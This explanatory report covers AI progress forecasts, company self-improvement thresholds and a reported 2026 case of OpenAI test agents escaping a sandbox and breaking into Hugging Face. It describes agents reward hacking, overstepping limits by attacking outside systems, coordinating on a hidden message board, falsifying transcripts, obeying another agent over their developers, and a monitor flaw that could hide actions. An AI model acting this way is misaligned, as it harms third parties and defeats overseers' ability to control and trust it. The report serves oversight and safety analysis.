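| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
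| AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, which experts may take years to validate formally |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests. He now thinks his main mistake was doubting that a faster trend that began in 2024 would continue.

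Todd and most other forecasters didn't expect AI to have a large effect on employment or economic output by now, and it hasn't. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is the most aggressive well-known scenario and has been among the most accurate. Events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

Davidson has also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that in 2023 he added recursive self-improvement to a well-known forecast of when AI would match people at most kinds of thinking. This moved the middle estimate from 2053 to 2043, but even 2043 now looks late. Self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect, so it cannot explain why progress was faster than he expected.

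This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that some ability is decades away, but it is weak evidence for a runaway. Forecasters would be wrong in the same way whether they underestimated a steady trend or missed an acceleration. The value of r depends on whether progress would keep speeding up without more chips, but the number of chips kept growing throughout the period Todd scored.

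### Pace and control

Loss of control requires ability, disposition and opportunity, and the growth formula describes only how fast ability might grow. It doesn't represent whether AI systems do what people want. A company could make ten years of progress in one year with systems that obeyed it throughout, or it could lose control of a system that had stopped improving.

An AI's abilities may not all improve at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as making training code more efficient, from broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. If only the narrow capabilities ran away, an AI could become extraordinarily good at optimising other AIs without becoming much better at deceiving people or surviving on its own.

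A faster pace would still make it harder to keep control of AI. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Ord adds that a single system with the wrong aims could corrupt every later one, and that bigger jumps between versions would leave less time to learn from systems that are only moderately dangerous.

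Those dangers depend on how the speed-up compares with the time people need to test and safeguard new systems. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, software takes 4.5 months to double at first, so a system that undergoes a month-long safety test is still close to the current one when the test ends. After about 15 months, the software would double before such a test finished.

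## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this. They were trying to pass a test of hacking skill. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. OpenAI's staff had built and trained the models, and no agent changed its own weights or made a successor.

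### The test and the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to find out how dangerous it could be and which safeguards it will need. Around 8 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each supposedly cut off from the others. Agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of what followed, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

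OpenAI and METR both published detailed accounts on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole affair, which had begun in the spring. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the week of the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked on the METR report at OpenAI's offices for six days.

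| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for others in a shared software service during training | Nothing |
| 26 May | Several reached the internet without permission | One team saw messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | They took administrator control of the shared service | An alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
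| 4–6 July | Their heavy use crashed the service | Staff found the intrusion and rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | They reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | They took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert went off, and staff began stopping the tests |

Hugging Face found the attack first, with help from its own AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that the attackers were probably its own agents, and it said so publicly a day later.

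By then the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. They had also read 956 stored passwords and keys belonging to OpenAI. The company reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Staff were able to stop the agents once they knew what was happening. They began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day.

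The team that saw the forbidden internet access in late May did not convey its significance to the people who handled the July outage. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

### How the agents worked together

About 1,200 agents found the July message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. METR describes a surprisingly organised effort. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group.

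The attack was also pointless. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They could have passed by submitting those flags, but they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each one. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

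OpenAI mostly describes the agents as searching Hugging Face for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits better with the fact that the agents already had the flags, but it has a weakness. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI models, and METR's chief scientist said that this analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, including the dates it covered.

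One agent called the attack "clearly unethical" and took no part in it. Another first reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as permission. The agent that posted the message had no authority to give permission.

### The causes OpenAI named

OpenAI found four patterns behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents picking up goals from one another.

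These agents hacked their reward much as the Darwin Gödel Machine agent did when it disabled its own check, but these agents broke into other companies' computers.

The agents' persistence made things worse because many of the tasks may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The test did not reward agents for reporting that a task was broken. OpenAI had also let the agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to see the most they could do. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way out of the sandbox and find the board.

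The communication probably grew out of OpenAI training its models to share work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to share work. The research model had also been in training while the first message board existed, so it may have learned then that leaving notes was useful.

Training also rewarded other bad habits. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI reviewed old training records and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on. This is good evidence that the habits grew during training, but weaker evidence that the rewards caused the July attack, because nobody has trained the same model without those rewards for comparison. OpenAI says only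 that the rewards may have contributed.

### Which safeguards were off

OpenAI protects its public products with several safeguards that it did not use in this test. Classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, the model has standing instructions to stay within bounds, and in OpenAI's coding agent a second model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI deliberately turned off the classifiers because it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do so. OpenAI had also been monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but that monitoring did not cover these tests.

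The missing layers probably mattered a great deal. In a test that OpenAI built later, the instructions and software from its ChatGPT product could cut the agents' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have been left, and they would have had few others to work with. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because the company improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

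The sandbox was supposed to make up for all this. OpenAI had tested it, and the agents had no direct connection to the internet. They could reach one shared service, which let them install ordinary software. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI called this a "highly isolated environment" when it first disclosed the incident. But the shared service had flaws that nobody knew about until the agents found them.

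By the time of the attack, OpenAI had reason to doubt the sandbox, because agents had taken over the same service in late June. Staff responded sensibly to what looked like a fault in one piece of software by closing the known holes, telling the developer and restarting the tests on 7 July. But the agents had also shown that they could find new holes, which these repairs did not prevent, and they were back on the internet within a day.

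### The first pause and the second escape

OpenAI stopped all work on the research model on 25 July and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation and a new rule that every test or reinforcement learning run must have a monitor if it involves a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol using tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run.

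The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also began training its models to stop and report when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

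The new safeguards failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent at least 20 questions to a public chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*, but no one stopped the run by hand until more than two hours later.

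The questions did no evident damage, but the incident shows that fixing the rewards was not enough. This time the training had correctly penalised the behaviour, but the agent did it anyway. OpenAI had also assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet, according to the company's report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). The events of July had already made that assumption doubtful.

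OpenAI paused again, this time stopping all training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools. It then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This finding doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

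Outside checks of the monitoring are also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in the version of the monitoring system OpenAI was using in July that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired every such flaw in its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

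### Other incidents that came to light

Once companies searched their old records, they found more cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) mentions attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Outsiders discovered that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, and the company admitted in September that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

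Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes similar incidents on a smaller scale, in which Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and got into the real systems of three organisations. Here too, Anthropic had turned off the safeguards against hacking for the tests. But Claude did not have to break out, because someone had misconfigured the outside test environment and left it connected to the internet.

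Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the break-ins, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 evaluation review adds*. The true rate is uncertain because the review missed some transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that the missed transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. So at least one model had entered a real organisation's systems half a year before anyone at Anthropic knew. Even a rate of one in thousands can lead to repeated break-ins when companies run hundreds of thousands of tests.

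### Loss of control or poor security

People who agree on the facts disagree about what kind of failure this was. Transformer, a publication about AI, called it a "textbook case of misalignment and loss of control", because the agents themselves chose to pursue their goal in a way their developers did not want. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, said in SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that the incident was less about models "going rogue" than about the infrastructure and controls around them. He argued that any system pursuing a goal will try paths nobody intended, so its limits must be placed where it cannot override them.

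Brandwine's view has a lot of support. OpenAI gave many agents the same password to a shared service, left its monitoring off and let a test continue after an alert, all of which go against ordinary security practice. The hundredfold drop in break-ins with different instructions and software also suggests that the agents had no fixed determination to attack anyone.

But poor security explains only how the agents could get out. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a LessWrong post, argues that they were trying to satisfy the scorer rather than do what their developers had asked. It disagrees with commentators who suggested that the models had obeyed their instructions too hard, and cites an experiment in which OpenAI models without safety training became more likely to side with a grader against their users or developers. The agents' own reasoning also supports the post's argument.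 One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and kept considering it, so the agents had not simply misunderstood the task.

OpenAI concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. That seems right, and it makes the incident a partial loss of control. For 11 days in July, nobody could direct or correct the agents, because nobody knew what they were doing. Once staff found out, they stopped the agents within about a day. Recovery was far too easy for the incident to meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, and on the scale that Stix and colleagues use, it is a "deviation", the mildest category.

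The agents also did much less to resist people than to deceive the scorer. They worked hard to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to mislead human reviewers. But a falsified transcript misleads anyone who reads it, so this finding is only of limited reassurance.

### Why the timing matters

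The harm happened during testing, before OpenAI had decided how to protect the public from these models. Developers often plan safeguards around release, when people outside the company can use a model. OpenAI was never going to release the research model, so a safeguard that started at release would not have covered it.

OpenAI was in effect relying on an inability argument: the agents were safe to test without the usual safeguards because they could not get out of the sandbox. This may well have been true of earlier models, even though the flaws in the shared service were presumably already there when those weaker agents used it. It stopped being true at some point in the spring, with no announcement or failed test to show that it had. A test for a dangerous ability has to be safe even if the model turns out to have that ability, but OpenAI was relying on a limit to the models' hacking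 ability that it had not yet measured and that ExploitGym was meant to measure.

An agent that found a password or a new flaw could post it on the message board for hundreds of others, including agents that started days later. This let the agents do more together without any change to their weights, so a test of one agent working alone would have underestimated what they could do.

The dates also give a rough idea of a real lead time. A team at OpenAI saw the first warning signs around 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. After discovering the attack, the company needed 73 days, with one failure along the way, before it was satisfied with its sandboxes and resumed training its best models. If it had started that work at the first warning, at the same pace, and kept the tests running, it would have finished about four weeks after the break-in began. Adding monitoring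 would have been quicker, since OpenAI already used it elsewhere. Stopping the tests would have been quicker still, and the on-call staff who looked into the alert on 27 June could have recommended it.

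## The capability thresholds AI companies set for themselves

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a policy that states how much AI must speed up or take over AI research before the company has to add safeguards. These policies are if-then commitments, in which a company chooses its response before its AI has the capability. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic came close enough to its threshold that the company, its outside reviewers and its critics disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

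### What each company wrote down

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of capability threshold, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even for a model it never plans to release. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how it complies with new laws, and kept the framework as the foundation of its approach.

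Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, also has two levels for AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now has one.

| Company and level | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
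| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security that should stop criminal groups and insiders |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security that should stop most attacks by capable states |
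| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities, fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Anthropic pursues the relevant goals in its safety roadmap |

Most of these safeguards protect against theft, which matters because a thief could use such a model to build better ones. But a model secured against theft can still misbehave inside the company that made it. Google DeepMind partly addresses this risk by requiring a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, before it uses such models widely in-house. Anthropic's goals include monitoring its own AI development.

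The companies also set different thresholds for how much AI progress can accelerate. Anthropic's is a factor of 2, while the second part of OpenAI's Critical definition amounts to a factor of 5. At five times the old pace, an ability that was 18 months away arrives in 3.6 months, and a safeguard that takes a year to build is more than eight months late. OpenAI would also wait several months to see whether the pace lasted, and even three months at that pace would bring 15 months of progress at the old one.

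The research-scientist agent is OpenAI's earlier warning sign, but the company has not explained what would count as one. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models already beat people at narrow research tasks and calls for a criterion that distinguishes such models from a research-scientist agent. It adds that OpenAI has never defined the safeguards that would meet its Critical standard. If the company reached that threshold tomorrow, it would first have to work out which safeguards it was waiting for.

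The High threshold is easier to picture. In a poll that made nearly the same comparison as the threshold, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer, although a preference in a small poll does not measure how much the model helps.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level came with its own safeguards. If models improved faster than Anthropic could put the safeguards in place, it promised to pause training until it caught up.

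Anthropic soon added thresholds for AI research to the policy, and in March 2025 it split them into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It would then need ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", in which Anthropic would identify the most pressing risks from a model with the wrong goals and explain what it had done about them.

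The upper level was a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which combines growth in the computing power used for training with gains from better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of progress in one would therefore be:

35 × 35 = 1,225, or roughly a 1,000-fold increase in a year

This level required at least ASL-4 security, which should protect a model's weights from state attackers.

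The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also covered cases where safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic could rely on temporary measures if they reduced the risk enough. Otherwise, it would withdraw the model from use.

After the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted in its change log that it had not fully followed the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and had left out of some tests basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as taking the best of several attempts. The most serious lapse concerned the early-warning buffer. The policy called for tests that would still leave a margin after a sixfold increase in scale, but in one field nobody had designed the tests to do that. Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead with its methods.

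Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. It said this would avoid rushed work, which is reasonable, but the longer interval also left more time for a model to improve between tests.

### Why it stopped promising to pause alone

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3, which has no threshold for an entry-level researcher and no general promise to pause.

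Anthropic (2026) said it based the rewrite on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Its central argument for dropping the pause was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, that "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). The careful developer would fall behind, and the danger would come from its competitors' models.

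Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has two lists, one of measures that Anthropic wants the whole industry to adopt and one of measures it will take regardless of what other companies do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the second list still includes ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic commits only to pursue goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list that it calls "ambitious but achievable". The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months.

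Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, argued that this left almost nothing to hold Anthropic to. Under the old levels, outsiders could see whether the company had done what it promised. Now Anthropic promises a strong argument that its models are safe, and decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He thought a company could always convince itself if enough depended on the answer. He also worried that a developer that no longer expects to pause may stop maintaining the ability to do so.

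He also objects that a leading company falls short of its own standard if it does less than the industry-wide list, since by Anthropic's own reasoning the list describes what it would take for everyone to keep AI safe. Anthropic could reply that meeting the standard alone would not make the world safe either. That reply works for a pause, which gives competitors time to overtake, but less well for monitoring or careful internal testing, which reduce the danger from Anthropic's models whatever anyone else does.

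Any company can also cite competition to justify relaxing its safety requirements. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to do so if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company reasons this way, each can wait for the others to pause first, and none of them does.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, defended version 3. He thinks the policy still serves its original purposes, which were to push the company to work on safeguards, to test practices that others might copy, and to build agreement about the risks. But in 2024 he had also expected voluntary commitments to give way to commercial pressure in the long run, and the loss of the unilateral pause closely resembles what he predicted.

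Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, released in April, made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

### The February and August reports

Anthropic's first Risk Report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Anthropic's models had begun to get nearly perfect scores on the relevant tests, so the tests could no longer show how close the models were to the threshold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to about one in six of the wider staff could still have disagreed, at a 95% confidence level.

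METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but criticized the argument for it. The survey's questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of information released since, including METR's own tests of the model.

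The second Risk Report, a 186-page document, came out on 14 August. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) noted. In a post also titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger interpreted the report as rating the risk from automated research low, but with less confidence than before.

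Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also received a private version of the report, which it found less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2.

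METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97. At that rate, two years of progress takes a year and six days. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". Both are accurate, but a public reader could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3.

### The verdict changes in November

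In five days METR published its findings and Anthropic reversed its verdict:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it in July |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met it |

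METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It treated the threshold as an early warning that a company can cross while its models are still fairly safe. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, she said that after reading their findings alongside the policy, she thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed.

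*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reconciles Anthropic's apparently contradictory statements of 9 and 10 November by noting that the first concerns a single model, Mythos 5.2, and the second the direction of the company's research. Anthropic called its assessment of Mythos 5.2 "uncertain". It based the later verdict on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in current models.

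A forecast is a sensible basis for an early warning, because safeguards take time to build. But relying on a forecast also makes it hard to say when Anthropic crossed the threshold. The company was forecasting faster progress in August too, and the private estimate was already within 2% of the threshold.

Anthropic did not announce new safeguards with the verdict, and Rodriguez reports that it said only that it was evaluating the implications. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who had defended the redactions in METR's report, had promised on 5 November to publish Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, along with new steps on safety and security, according to ETV Bharat. The policy provides for wider monitoring of what Anthropic's models do, stronger computer security and more attempts to find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența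 artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Under an if-then commitment, companies are supposed to have the safeguards ready when they reach the threshold, but Anthropic was still deciding what the threshold meant after declaring that it had passed it.

### How the wording can decide the answer

Readers of version 3 found that "two years of progress in one" could mean either that AI doubles the pace at which models improve or that it doubles how much each researcher gets done. In version 3.1, Anthropic said it meant the pace of model improvement.

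The two can be far apart, because progress also depends on computing power. Suppose that researchers' work and computing power matter equally, so that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of each. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and the number of chips stays the same, progress speeds up by:

√2 ≈ 1.4

To double the pace, researchers would have to become four times as productive. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated that their own output had increased by that much. If the threshold refers to productivity, the company might have crossed it then, though people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

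The baseline is also unclear. METR estimates that the present pace is 1.9 times that of March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the pace in 2018–2024. Some measures of AI progress were already rising faster from 2024. If the pace had risen by, hypothetically, 20% between the two periods, METR's 1.9 would become about 2.3 when measured against 2018–2024.

The factor could also be lower. In August Anthropic's test was "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post. The policy concerns a doubling caused by AI. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, and on that estimate, AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.7. The same data give 1.7, 1.9 or 2.3, depending on how one reads Anthropic's wording, which the company has already clarified once.

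OpenAI ran into a similar problem with its threshold for hacking ability. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had classed the public model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Another person suggested that Critical might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

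### Who has to prove what

METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, the estimate can't prove that Anthropic has doubled its pace or that it hasn't. Better measurement would narrow the interval, but slowly. If later estimates were equally imprecise in proportion, the central figure would have to rise above about 2.5 to prove that Anthropic had doubled its pace, or fall below about 1.4 to rule it out. Between those figures, the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof.

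OpenAI took on that burden for hacking. It concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in a later model, and announced this the next day. By the same rule, Anthropic would have declared its research threshold met in August, because it privately thought a speedup above a factor of 2 was plausible. It took 88 days longer to do so. In that time, a company working at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in about six months.

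Measurement takes time even when everyone cooperates. Anthropic's August report covered models as they stood on 15 July, and METR published its review of that report on 5 November, almost four months later. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, while Mowshowitz counts a new model about every two months. Version 3 does require an update within 30 days if an internal model changes the risk assessment, but only once Anthropic realises that it has.

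The estimates also vary. Anthropic's documents during the autumn gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7, and METR later estimated 1.9. These figures do not all measure quite the same thing, but they differ by more than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so a single estimate just below 2 should not reassure anyone.

### The company as its own judge

Each company decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold, and each has a strong interest in the answer. A company's business plan can depend on the same ability that triggers its threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that its plans depend on "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals without this.

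Outside reviewers help, but within limits that the company sets. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing. By contrast, METR had to publish its later assessment of Anthropic's pace without most of the evidence.

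Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, has been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It did not ask for one in August, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic and METR arranged the reviews that took place. OpenAI has had even less outside scrutiny on self-improvement. Outside groups tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and hacking and whether it would hide what it could do, but none assessed self-improvement, as the LessWrong critique of OpenAI's threshold points out.

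It counts in Anthropic's favour that it gave METR access, and that METR then published a less reassuring view than the company's own. METR's findings may have prompted the verdict of 10 November. But Anthropic had told investors on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold, so it was probably already heading towards that verdict. Investors can also sue over a misleading prospectus, a legal risk that a voluntary safety report mostly doesn't carry.

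A company that judges itself can be wrong without being dishonest. Anthropic had identified the relevant threshold and installed classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, but the August report disclosed that those classifiers had contained a gap for eleven months before the company noticed.

### When a revised threshold reflects learning

Anthropic defends its revisions by saying that nobody could have written a good policy in 2023. This is at least partly true, and keeping early mistakes for the sake of consistency would not make a company safer. The first version relied on placeholder tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and Anthropic replaced them with tests it considered stronger. In March 2025 it split the research threshold in two, separating a model that can do a junior researcher's job from one that transforms the pace of the field, and gave each its own safeguards.

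Other changes are harder to defend as learning. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated that standard. It also dropped the threshold for an entry-level researcher two weeks after writing that it could barely rule out that the threshold had been reached.

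Neither case proves bad faith. People learn most about a threshold as they approach it, which is also when it is hardest to keep, so the timing fits both bad faith and an honest change of mind. The content of a change is better evidence than its timing. A developer that learns its test is poor can adopt a better one and keep the safeguard. Anthropic did something like this when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, before it wrote version 3, by promising to report on the sabotage risk of every later model that was clearly more capable, instead of relying only on the disputed judgement about entry-level researchers. Dropping the pause went further, because it also removed the consequence of crossing the threshold.

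Delaying looser rules could make it easier to tell genuine corrections from changes made to avoid a requirement. Stricter rules could take effect at once, and looser ones only after six months, or only for models whose training had not begun. A company could then still correct its mistakes, but it could not relax a requirement just as a model was about to trigger it.

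## The 2026 call to slow down, and the laws on frontier AI

In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on how fast AI improves. A slower pace is itself a safeguard because it leaves more time to build others. But the main laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to disclose risks. None of them limits the pace of improvement or imposes a duty that takes effect when research speeds up.

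### The option to pause

In its June report on how much of its code Claude writes, Anthropic argued that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI. It did not propose using the option immediately, but said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

A coordinated pause would require well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Arms-control treaties have solved similar problems, but the inspections and trust behind them took decades to build. A single company could pause immediately,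 but this would mostly change which company was in the lead.

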